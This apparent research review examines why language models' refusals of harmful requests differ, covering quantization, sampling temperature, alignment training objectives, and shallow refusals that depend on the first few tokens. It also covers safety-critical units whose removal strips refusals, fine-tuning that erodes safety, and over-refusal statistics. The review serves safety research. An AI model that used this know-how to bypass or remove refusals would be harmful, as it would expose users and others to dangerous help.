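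Suppose a model can begin its answer with only two words, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. For one harmful request, the refusal word scores 2 points higher. The probability of a refusal is 100% at a temperature of 0, 98% at 0.5 and 88% at 1. For a second request, the compliance word scores 2 points higher, so those percentages are the probabilities of compliance.

At a temperature of 0, the model always refuses the first request and always complies with the second, a failure rate of 50%. At a temperature of 1, the expected failure rate is still 50%, but two tries at the same request would have different outcomes 21% of the time. Temperature can therefore make a model's decisions much less stable without changing its average failure rate.

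Prasad and Pal found a similar pattern in real models. Among vulnerable models, their measure of decision instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. But the study's four models fulfilled the smallest share of harmful requests (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, possibly because more of the responses were incoherent.

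A lower temperature isn't always safer. *Q-resafe* gives an example in which reducing the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 produced a harmful answer. One of its test settings uses 49 responses to each request, generated with different sampling settings. An attacker who can choose among that many will usually succeed more often than the average response does.

Prasad and Pal tested every precision at six temperatures to see whether quantization and higher temperature make each other's effects worse. If quantization alone added 4 points to the failure rate and a higher temperature alone added 3, independent effects would add up to 7. The combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the separate effects, and often smaller. On their index, where negative values mean the combined effect was smaller than the sum, the results ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. A developer who makes both changes should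 therefore not expect them to systematically amplify each other, but has to sample each prompt several times to see how stable the refusals are.

### Are weakly aligned models more vulnerable?

SmolLM3-3B, the clear failure in Prasad and Pal's study, was also the least safe of their nine models before quantization. This suggests that quantization mainly harms models with weak alignment. Such models may make more borderline decisions, which small rounding errors in the weights can change.

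The rise from 18.5% to 36.0% looks large partly because the model started from a high failure rate. Its odds of failure rose about 2.5-fold, and the same increase in odds would take a model that fails 2% of the time to only 4.8%. A larger rise in percentage points therefore doesn't, on its own, show that quantization affected this model more than the others. The stronger evidence is that most of the other models didn't get worse at all.

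The HarmBench results from Xu and colleagues partly support the idea of borderline decisions. Five of their models refused fewer than 52% of the prompts at 16 bits. With a 4-bit cache, these five stopped refusing between 10% and 20% of the prompts they had refused before. Of the six models that had refused more than 60%, four lost at most 5.3% of their refusals, but Phi-3.5-mini lost 15.8% and Qwen2.5 7B lost 85.5%. The first five models' overall refusal rates hardly fell, because they also started refusing prompts they had previously answered. Mixtral's rate rose from 37.5% to 38.4%.

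A model that reliably refuses harmful requests before quantization can still become less safe afterwards. Llama 3.2 1B refused every harmful request in Kadadekar's baseline, according to the judge, but had some of the largest losses with AWQ and GPTQ. Phi-2 had the weakest baseline of the six models and lost nothing with Q4_K_M, but lost 28 points with GPTQ. Weak alignment may make a model more vulnerable, but the rounding method and the model's internal structure can matter as much.

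Quantization damaged Qwen2.5 7B more generally. With a 4-bit cache, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and it refused 97.2% of harmless prompts. It lost most of its abilities along with its refusals, which any ordinary quality test would reveal. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at the same bit width, so an operator monitoring only perplexity would have missed its changed answers.

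### How much of the variation does quantization explain?

Quantization can account for almost none of the differences in safety or for most of them, depending on which bit widths a researcher compares. Xu and colleagues measured these refusal rates on the 320 HarmBench prompts, using the simple method with one scale per token:

| | 16-bit cache | 4-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 16.6% |
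| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 18.4% |
| Average | 56.4% | 55.3% | 20.8% |

In the 16-bit and 4-bit columns alone, the average refusal rates are 1.1 points apart, so each lies 0.55 points from the overall average. With eight refusal rates, the sum of squares for precision is 8 × 0.55², or about 2.4. The total sum of squares is about 1,725, so precision accounts for 0.1% of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between the models.

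With 2 bits instead of 4, each column's average lies 17.8 points from the overall average, and the sum of squares for precision is about 2,538 out of 3,611, or 70%. The two calculations use the same models and rounding method and differ only in bit width.

The choice of models matters too, as the same calculation with other sets from this study shows:

| Models | Precisions compared | Share for precision | Share for model | Remainder |
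|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four above | 16 and 4 bits | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| The four plus Qwen2.5 7B | 16 and 4 bits | 8% | 68% | 24% |
| All 11 | 16 and 4 bits | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| The four above | 16 and 2 bits | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| All 11 | 16 and 2 bits | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The remainder combines measurement noise with the interaction between model and precision. Qwen2.5 7B accounts for most of it in the second and third rows, because its refusal rate falls from 62.5% to 18.1% at 4 bits while the other models' rates barely change. In those rows, the interaction matters much more than the average effect of precision.

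Banterhearts' reports contain a similar reversal. *Technical Report 136*, which compared 4-bit and 8-bit models within Ollama, attributed less than 5% of the variation in safety to quantization and more than 95% to the choice of serving software. *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), which also included 2-bit models, attributed 57% of the total "safety cost" to quantization and 41% to the software. The reports calculate their percentages differently, but the wider range of precisions is an obvious reason for quantization's larger share.

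Each factor's share of variance therefore depends on which models and precisions are compared. Among the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the four models above, the choice of model affects safety far more than precision does, but precision matters more if one of those models has to be quantized to 2 bits with the same simple method. The 99.7% in the first row doesn't measure the effect of alignment training, because the four models also differ in pretraining, architecture and size.

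## How does alignment training produce refusals?

Alignment training changes the values of a model's parameters, but not how many there are or how many bits each one takes. A base model can already write a refusal because its pretraining text contains plenty of them, so alignment training mainly has to make refusal more likely than compliance when a request is harmful.

A model writes one token at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. A change in the odds of the first few tokens can determine the whole answer, so two models with the same size and precision could fail at very different rates.

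### Example refusals

For a harmful request *x* and an example refusal made up of the tokens *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to lower this loss:

loss = −log *p*(*r*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) − log *p*(*r*₃ | *x*, *r*₁, *r*₂) − …

Here *p*(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after the request and the first token. A probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while a small one adds a lot. In this invented example, each word is one token:

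| Next word of the refusal | Probability in the base model | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| cannot | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The first two words of the refusal account for 93% of the loss. If training raises the probability of each to 90% and leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged, the probability of the whole refusal rises from 0.4% to 55%.

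Refusals can be a small part of the training data. Tice and colleagues list 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples in the Olmo 3 recipe, of which 10,957 (about 0.5%) come from CoCoNot, one of its safety sets. Harmless examples matter too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) mixes in general instructions because its safety data pairs short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on that data alone might learn to refuse short requests of any kind.

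### Rewards and preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model gives each response *y* a score *R*(*x*, *y*). According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training then maximizes

average *R*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(*p* / *p*₀) over the trained model's responses, where *p* is the probability of a response under the trained model and *p*₀ is its probability under the starting model. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the model could move towards strange responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

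The best possible solution has a simple form. The trained model's probability for each response is proportional to

*p*₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*<sup>*R*(*x*, *y*) / β</sup>

Suppose the starting model refuses a request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, and training gives a reward of 1 for refusal and 0 for compliance. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by *e*², or about 7.4, so the model refuses 45% of the time. With β at 0.2, the factor is *e*⁵, or about 148, and the model refuses 94% of the time. The two models would have failure rates of 55% and 6%, although they share a base model, a size and a reward. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the example shows that β, which is not part of any model label, could produce a ninefold gap in failure rates.

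Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without the reward model. For a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one *y*<sub>l</sub>, it lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [*p*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)] − β log [*p*(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)] )

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take a request for help with a burglary, with a refusal as the preferred response and a set of instructions as the rejected one. The probabilities are invented, and β is 0.1:

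| | Refusal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the starting model | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability after some training | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Log of the ratio | +4.61 | −4.61 |
| Multiplied by β | +0.46 | −0.46 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. After training, the difference is 0.92, σ(0.92) is 0.72, and the loss is 0.34. The pair's weight in the next update also falls from 0.50 to 0.28, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

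The loss depends only on the difference between the two columns. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods don't specify how the probability of each individual response should change. If the refusal had become ten times less likely and the instructions 100,000 times less likely, the loss would be the same. The model might then write different instructions that weren't in the pair.

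A good training score doesn't guarantee a safer model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with direct preference optimization (DPO). In one attempt, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The paper attributes this to a strong existing tendency to comply and a small dataset.

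### What the examples contain

What a model learns from the same formulas depends on who writes the responses and how. To build its preference pairs, *How I Aligned Your Model* has the model answer each harmful request several times. If the model produces both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred response and the unsafe answer the rejected one, so the model learns from its own mistakes and in its own style.

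*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Constitutional AI as a method in which people write a set of principles and feedback from an AI replaces some of the human feedback. The developer can then change the model's behaviour by rewriting a principle and generating new feedback, without asking people to label every example again. Other methods train the model to reason explicitly about safety requirements before it answers. This gives the model practice at working out why a request is harmful, which might help it handle requests unlike those in its training data.

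To find out whether such differences extend to the model's internals, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three copies of each of three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained one copy on plain refusals, one on refusals preceded by reasoning, and one on preference pairs using ORPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version during training.

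They then measured how each copy's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. In all three base models, the copy trained on plain refusals and the copy trained on preferences resembled each other more than either resembled the copy trained on reasoning. In the Llama and Qwen models, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after refusal or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning training.

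The training method can therefore change how a model of fixed size produces a refusal, as well as how often it refuses. ORPO used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, however, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method. Small differences may also be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one finished model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 7% of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

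### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training often changes little beyond the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. It measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at every token of those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

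They also tested the reverse case by starting the base models' answers with a refusal:

| | Harmful answers, no opening supplied | After "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |

Models without any alignment training were almost as safe as aligned ones when their answers started with a few words of refusal. This is the best evidence that alignment training could produce a very large safety difference by changing only how likely an answer is to open with such a phrase. Consistent with this, the aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

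Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B's safeguards are concentrated in the very first tokens.

### Why the training signal concentrates there

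The training data is part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues note that people who write example refusals don't naturally begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, adds that the early tokens often distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones in preference data.

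Two papers from 2026 trace the pattern to the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, analyse supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their argument generalizes the five-word refusal above. After the opening, the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal, so the later tokens have little left to teach. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, they prove that

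size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < *C* × √(2ε)

where *C* is a limit on how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw scores for the next token. As ε approaches zero, so does the gradient.

In a test of the assumption on 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers, the probabilities that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token rose sharply after the first positions, as expected, but only to around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit is *C*, which rules out almost nothing. The measurements support the general idea, but the proof doesn't show how small the gradients are in real models.

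Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that lowers expected harm while penalizing drift. Let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the expected harm of the full answer, given its first *t* tokens. Young proves that the contribution of position *t* to the gradient is

the average of Cov( *h*<sub>t</sub> , ∇ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens) )

The second quantity is the parameter change that would make token *y*<sub>t</sub> more likely. The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could promote at this point make the answer more or less harmful.

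Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "Sure" and are all harmful, and the other half begin with "Sorry" and are all harmless. The expected harm is 0.5 before the first word and either 1 or 0 after it. Later words can't change it, so the covariance at later positions is zero and those positions contribute nothing.

Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the developer optimizes them. Because all positions share the same parameters, Young expects training to change later tokens somewhat, but in ways unrelated to harm. The conclusion follows only if the early tokens determine whether an answer is harmful. In a long answer that starts innocently and turns dangerous halfway, the later tokens would get a signal too. The paper is also purely theoretical.

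Experiments suggest that the depth can vary even with a standard loss. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did, averaged over three models. One possible reason is that DPO trains the model on complete harmful answers it is given, while Young's proof concerns answers the model writes itself.

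Reasoning before answering changes where safety training has its effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studied models that write an assessment of the request and a decision before the reply. The effect was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, so the decision controlled the reply.

The term "shallow" describes a model's output better than its ability to recognize harmful content. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs of this recognition become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs appear mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and hardly at all in the answer's own tokens. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even though it has the information needed to stop.

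### How many components do refusals depend on?

Safety may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, plus a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple task should need few components. To test this, they sorted the units of Llama 2 7B Chat by whether they mattered for safety, for general ability, for both or for neither, and removed one group at a time:

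| Units removed | Share of all units | Attack success rate, no system prompt | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 58.3 |
| Safety only | 1.3% | 84% | 56.9 |
| Ability only | 13.3% | 48% | 42.7 |
| Neither | 14.8% | 19% | 55.5 |

Removing the safety units reduced refusals far more than removing ten times as many other units, and it barely affected the model's ability. In Llama 3 8B, removing 1.4% of the units raised the rate of complying with harmful requests from 29% to 93%. Li and Kim also report that keeping 7.5% of the components fixed during later training preserved the model's safety.

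The experiment shows that those units are necessary for refusals in these two models, but not that they are sufficient or that alignment training changed only them. Nguyen and colleagues found that how concentrated the effect is depends on the model and the training method. In Gemma 2 9B, training on plain refusals and preference training both spread the effect almost evenly over the tested components. In Llama 3.1 8B trained on plain refusals, one component stood out, but it worked against refusing.

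If refusals depend on a small part of a model, that would help explain why people can deliberately remove them from open models without changing the models' size or most of their abilities. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a Llama model edited in this way.

### Consequences for models of the same size

Two models of equal size can hold their refusals at different depths, and researchers have tested this directly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The table gives attack success rates:

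| | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings tried | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also became much larger at later tokens, as intended. The model's general helpfulness score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Since the second model got more safety training, the added depth may not account for all of the improvement. A test with plain requests and no attack would have shown little difference between the two models.

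Later training for other skills can weaken refusals, and the damage differs between models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models of about the same size on harmless data and measured how often they then answered harmful requests:

| Harmless training data | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
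| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Llama and Gemma started out equally safe, but after training on summaries, Llama's failure rate was nearly 12 times Gemma's. With a limit on how far the first five tokens could drift during this training, Llama's rate rose only to 3.2%. This is good evidence that changes to those tokens caused most of Llama's loss of safety.

Shallowness can't fully explain the difference between the two models, because the measured effects of alignment training in Gemma 7B were also concentrated in the first few tokens. Something else must have protected Gemma, perhaps a wider margin between refusing and complying at the first word. The same mechanism may also have weakened the much larger Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, but this is only an inference.

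The link to small numerical disturbances is the least tested. Liu and colleagues added random noise to Llama 3 8B's activations, with a spread one-tenth that of the activations themselves, and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 10.7% to 25.7%. Noise in the weights raised it to as much as 16.7%, and quantization had a similar kind of effect. The activation noise also lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 67.8% to 56.9%.

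More of the usual safety training lowered the failure rates but barely changed the model's sensitivity to noise. After 100 further steps, the failure rate was 6.7% without noise and 21.1% with it, a gap of 14.4 points, compared with 15.0 before those steps. A final stage tested the model under small random changes to its weights and adjusted it accordingly, which lowered the failure rate with noise to 19.9%.

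Noise or rounding would plausibly weaken shallow refusals more, because a model with shallow refusals rarely recovers from a wrong first word. Suppose noise or rounding makes a model open with the wrong word on 10% of harmful requests. If its refusals are shallow, it gives harmful answers to nearly 10% of the requests. If it has learned to recover 80% of the time, it gives harmful answers to only 2%. But a shallow refusal could still be very stable if its first word is much more probable than any alternative, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare models with refusals of different depths. Adding the same noise to Llama 2 7B Chat and to its recovery-trained copy would test this directly.

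## What happens when only the alignment training changes?

Experiments that train copies of one model differently show that post-training alone can change safety scores several-fold, for better or worse. But most of these experiments change more than alignment training, and they usually produce only one model per training recipe, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Refusals after each stage of post-training

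The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of its OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models from successive stages of post-training, so outsiders can compare the stages. For *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues gave these and other models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of these as sensitive, such as those on domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign, such as those on the importance of family.

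These are the results for the OLMo 3 model with 32 billion parameters on the sensitive questions. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the model's answers came to the average answer of people in each country:

| Last completed stage | Questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimization | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

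The refusal rate almost quadrupled while model size stayed the same. In both the OLMo and Tulu families, the gap between refusal rates for sensitive and benign questions widened at every stage. The last Tulu model comes from a later release, Tulu 3.1, so that family's final step may include other changes.

Size predicted this gap much less well. Across 17 models with published parameter counts, the rank correlation between size and the gap was 0.169 (p = 0.517). A model with only 7 billion parameters had the widest gap, 37.6 percentage points. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe, not parameter count, drives these refusals. That conclusion is too strong for 17 models, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

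The study measures over-refusal, since its survey questions, such as those about religious tolerance, are harmless, but the claim is about harmful compliance. A model that refuses more survey questions may also refuse dangerous requests more often, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models.

Alignment training also may not have caused the whole increase. The largest rise, 17 points, came in the final stage. That stage uses rule-based rewards, which are poorly suited to teaching judgements about harm, so the extra caution may be a side effect.

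The training seems to have changed the models' willingness to answer more than their knowledge. Just before a model refused a sensitive question, it still assigned probabilities to the possible answers. On average, these were slightly closer to the human answers than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). Adjusting one pattern in a model's internal activity could also move its refusal rate from 0% to 100%.

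### 1,601 ways to train a few small models

The largest set of experiments on alignment training comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks, deception, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each using about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

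The agents worked on five models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo 3 7B. Their developers had already post-trained all five, so the experiment tests the effect of extra alignment training on finished assistants. The researchers matched each failure with a model that had plenty of room to improve, which probably made the gains larger than a typical model's would be.

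For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Suppose a model responds safely to 60% of prompts before the training and 90% after it. Its failure rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, so the training has closed 75% of the gap to fully safe responses. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five tests, and the score was zero if the model failed to improve on even one test.

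The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap, cutting failures more than fivefold. The best method against sycophancy closed only 26%, leaving about three-quarters of the failures. Alignment training can therefore change failure rates several-fold at a fixed model size, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of failure.

To see how much the choice of method matters, Chen and colleagues also audited a few methods from different points in the ranking. In these audits, one language model invents situations that might draw out the bad behaviour and scores the responses from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst:

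| Method's position in the ranking | Deception (Gemma 2 2B) | Prompt injection (Qwen3.5-2B) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Two copies of the same small model could end up almost as far apart as 8 and 2 on this scale, depending only on the method the agents used. The ranking included only methods that improved results on every scored test and preserved the model's general abilities. Even so, the method near the bottom made deception worse than it was without extra training.

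Training can also improve a model's score on one test without making the model safer in general. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each tried to improve Phi-4-mini's score on one test. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. But when the researchers tried each team's winning method on three refusal tests that the team hadn't worked on, the average score hardly changed. A large difference between two finished models on one public test could therefore mean only that one developer's training suited that test better.

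A model could easily score well by refusing too many requests. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected because their models refused too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted methods. One rejected method produced a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Over-refusal was also a problem in larger models. Agents trained GLM-4-32B for a week to reduce ten failures at once, and over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The best accepted version closed 9% of the gap for help with harmful activities, while the highest-scoring rejected version closed 43%. At a fixed size, a developer can therefore lower the failure rate a good deal by making the model more cautious, but teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is harder.

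### More safety training doesn't always mean fewer failures

The amount of training data was a poor guide to how well a method worked. Chen and colleagues could determine the training set size for 1,449 of the methods. The typical size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Within each kind of failure, the better methods mostly hadn't used more data. The clear exception was power seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth averaged 286 examples and the highest-scoring tenth averaged 530.

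These comparisons are observational. Methods with more data also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that adding examples to a given method would be useless. It does suggest that an outsider can't judge how good a developer's alignment training is by the amount of data it uses.

The training method mattered more than the source of the data, at least for sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. When the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 6.0% of the gap using public datasets and 4.5% using any data the agents could build. When the agents could also train the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. With no restriction on the method, the best one closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, so the small difference between the first two may be due to chance.

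A small, well-chosen dataset can also have a large effect. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Tulu 3, by comparison, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. The resulting Opus model scored 65% in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already been trained on some alignment data, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

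Experienced researchers also propose safety training that doesn't work. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. For three of the seven, no idea improved every test while preserving the model's abilities. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, so they might have done better under normal conditions.

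Training on publicly available safety datasets can even make a model less safe, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts*. They built 5,747 requests for help with crimes from Chinese and American court cases, and counted a response as unsafe if it gave any assistance. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 responded unsafely to 15% of the American requests, and Qwen3 of the same size, with reasoning off, to 50%.

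Wang and colleagues then trained both models further on six public safety datasets, one at a time, using supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. They mixed in general-purpose examples to keep the training stable. Llama became significantly less safe in every case, and Qwen3 showed no consistent improvement.

The researchers blame the datasets' narrow coverage of realistic crimes. The general-purpose examples may also have contributed. Before the extra training, Llama's safe responses were mostly curt refusals, and only about 1% of its responses warned the user and suggested a lawful alternative. Such responses became more common after the training, and writing more than a curt refusal gives a model more opportunities to include something useful to a criminal. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to train another copy on the general-purpose examples alone.

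These results suggest that adding safety data doesn't always make a model safer. They are consistent with the claim that differences in alignment training explain differences in safety, because the failure rate changed when the training did. A high failure rate doesn't prove that a model's developer neglected safety, since the developer may have done a lot of safety training that didn't work.

### Two distillation methods on the same base

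Some of the largest changes at a fixed size come from training that isn't aimed at safety. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with two models distilled from the same base. The version that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning scored 2.6 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, down from 56.9. The Cogito models' distillation method lowered the score only moderately. On Qwen2.5 14B, the R1 method again lowered the score sharply, while the Cogito method raised it.

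The "adversarial robustness" tests here measure how well a model classifies harmless text, for example as a positive or negative film review, after someone has altered the wording to mislead it. They have little to do with harmful requests, since a model could do badly on them and still refuse to explain how to make a poison.

Even as a measure of classification, a score of 2.6 is suspiciously low. Most of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right a third to half of the time. The score may be this low because the distilled model often didn't answer in a form the scoring program could recognize.

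Deniz and colleagues have another explanation. A model that only copies a teacher's exact reasoning never gets corrected on text it writes itself, which they think makes it overconfident and easily misled by small changes. As evidence, they compared the models' internal activity on 50 altered prompts. Similarity to the original Llama averaged 0.09 for the R1 version and 0.83 for the Cogito version, where 1 means the same pattern. This confirms that the R1 method changed the model much more, but it doesn't show whether the R1 version's low score came from bad judgements or badly formatted answers.

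The 23-point drop in the R1 version's safety-alignment score is more relevant to the claim. If we read the scores as failure rates, the rate rose nearly eightfold, from 3.4% to 26.6%. This is strong evidence that post-training can produce a several-fold safety gap between two 8B models. But DeepSeek was training for reasoning, so the gap shows the effect of post-training that neglects safety, not of replacing one kind of safety training with another.

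Two Mistral models with 24 billion parameters show a smaller gap of this kind on the crime requests from Wang and colleagues. The reasoning model, Magistral, responded unsafely to the American requests 75% of the time, compared with 54% for its ordinary counterpart.

### Similar recipes at two sizes

The same alignment training can help a large model and fail to help a small one. For *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (2026), Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues built medical assistants from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models at two sizes. They fine-tuned each base model on mostly medical examples and merged its weights with those of the original developer's assistant. Then they used direct preference optimization to make the merged model safer, partly with examples in 20 styles of jailbreak.

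They tested the Aloe models on ten kinds of jailbreak, along with the original developers' assistants and Med42, an independent medical model based on Llama 3. These are the average attack success rates:

| Post-training | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 70 or 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, by Meta | 17% | 15% |
| Llama, by the Aloe team | 22% | 7% |
| Llama, by the Med42 team | 20% | 28% |
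| Qwen, by Alibaba | 29% | 14% |
| Qwen, by the Aloe team | 27% | 8% |

Among the 70B Llama models, the attack success rate was four times as high for Med42 as for Aloe. This supports the claim about alignment training, since the two models are the same size and have closely related base models. Among the 8B Llama models, the rates were much closer, between 17% and 22%.

Alignment recipe and model size interact, so the effect of each depends on the other. Compared with Meta's training, the Aloe recipe roughly halved the failure rate at 70B but raised it at 8B. The 70B Llama was much safer than the 8B one with Aloe's training, about equally safe with Meta's, and less safe with Med42's.

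Whether recipe or size matters more therefore depends on the starting model. For a developer using the 70B Med42 model, switching to the Aloe recipe would reduce failures by 21 points, while switching to the small Med42 model would reduce them by 8. For a developer using the 8B Aloe model, the best available change of recipe would reduce failures by 5 points, while switching to the larger Aloe model would reduce them by 15.

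Larger models might benefit more because they learn more from the same examples. That would fit Canale's finding that larger models need fewer examples to correct some failures, and Anthropic's early finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped larger models more.

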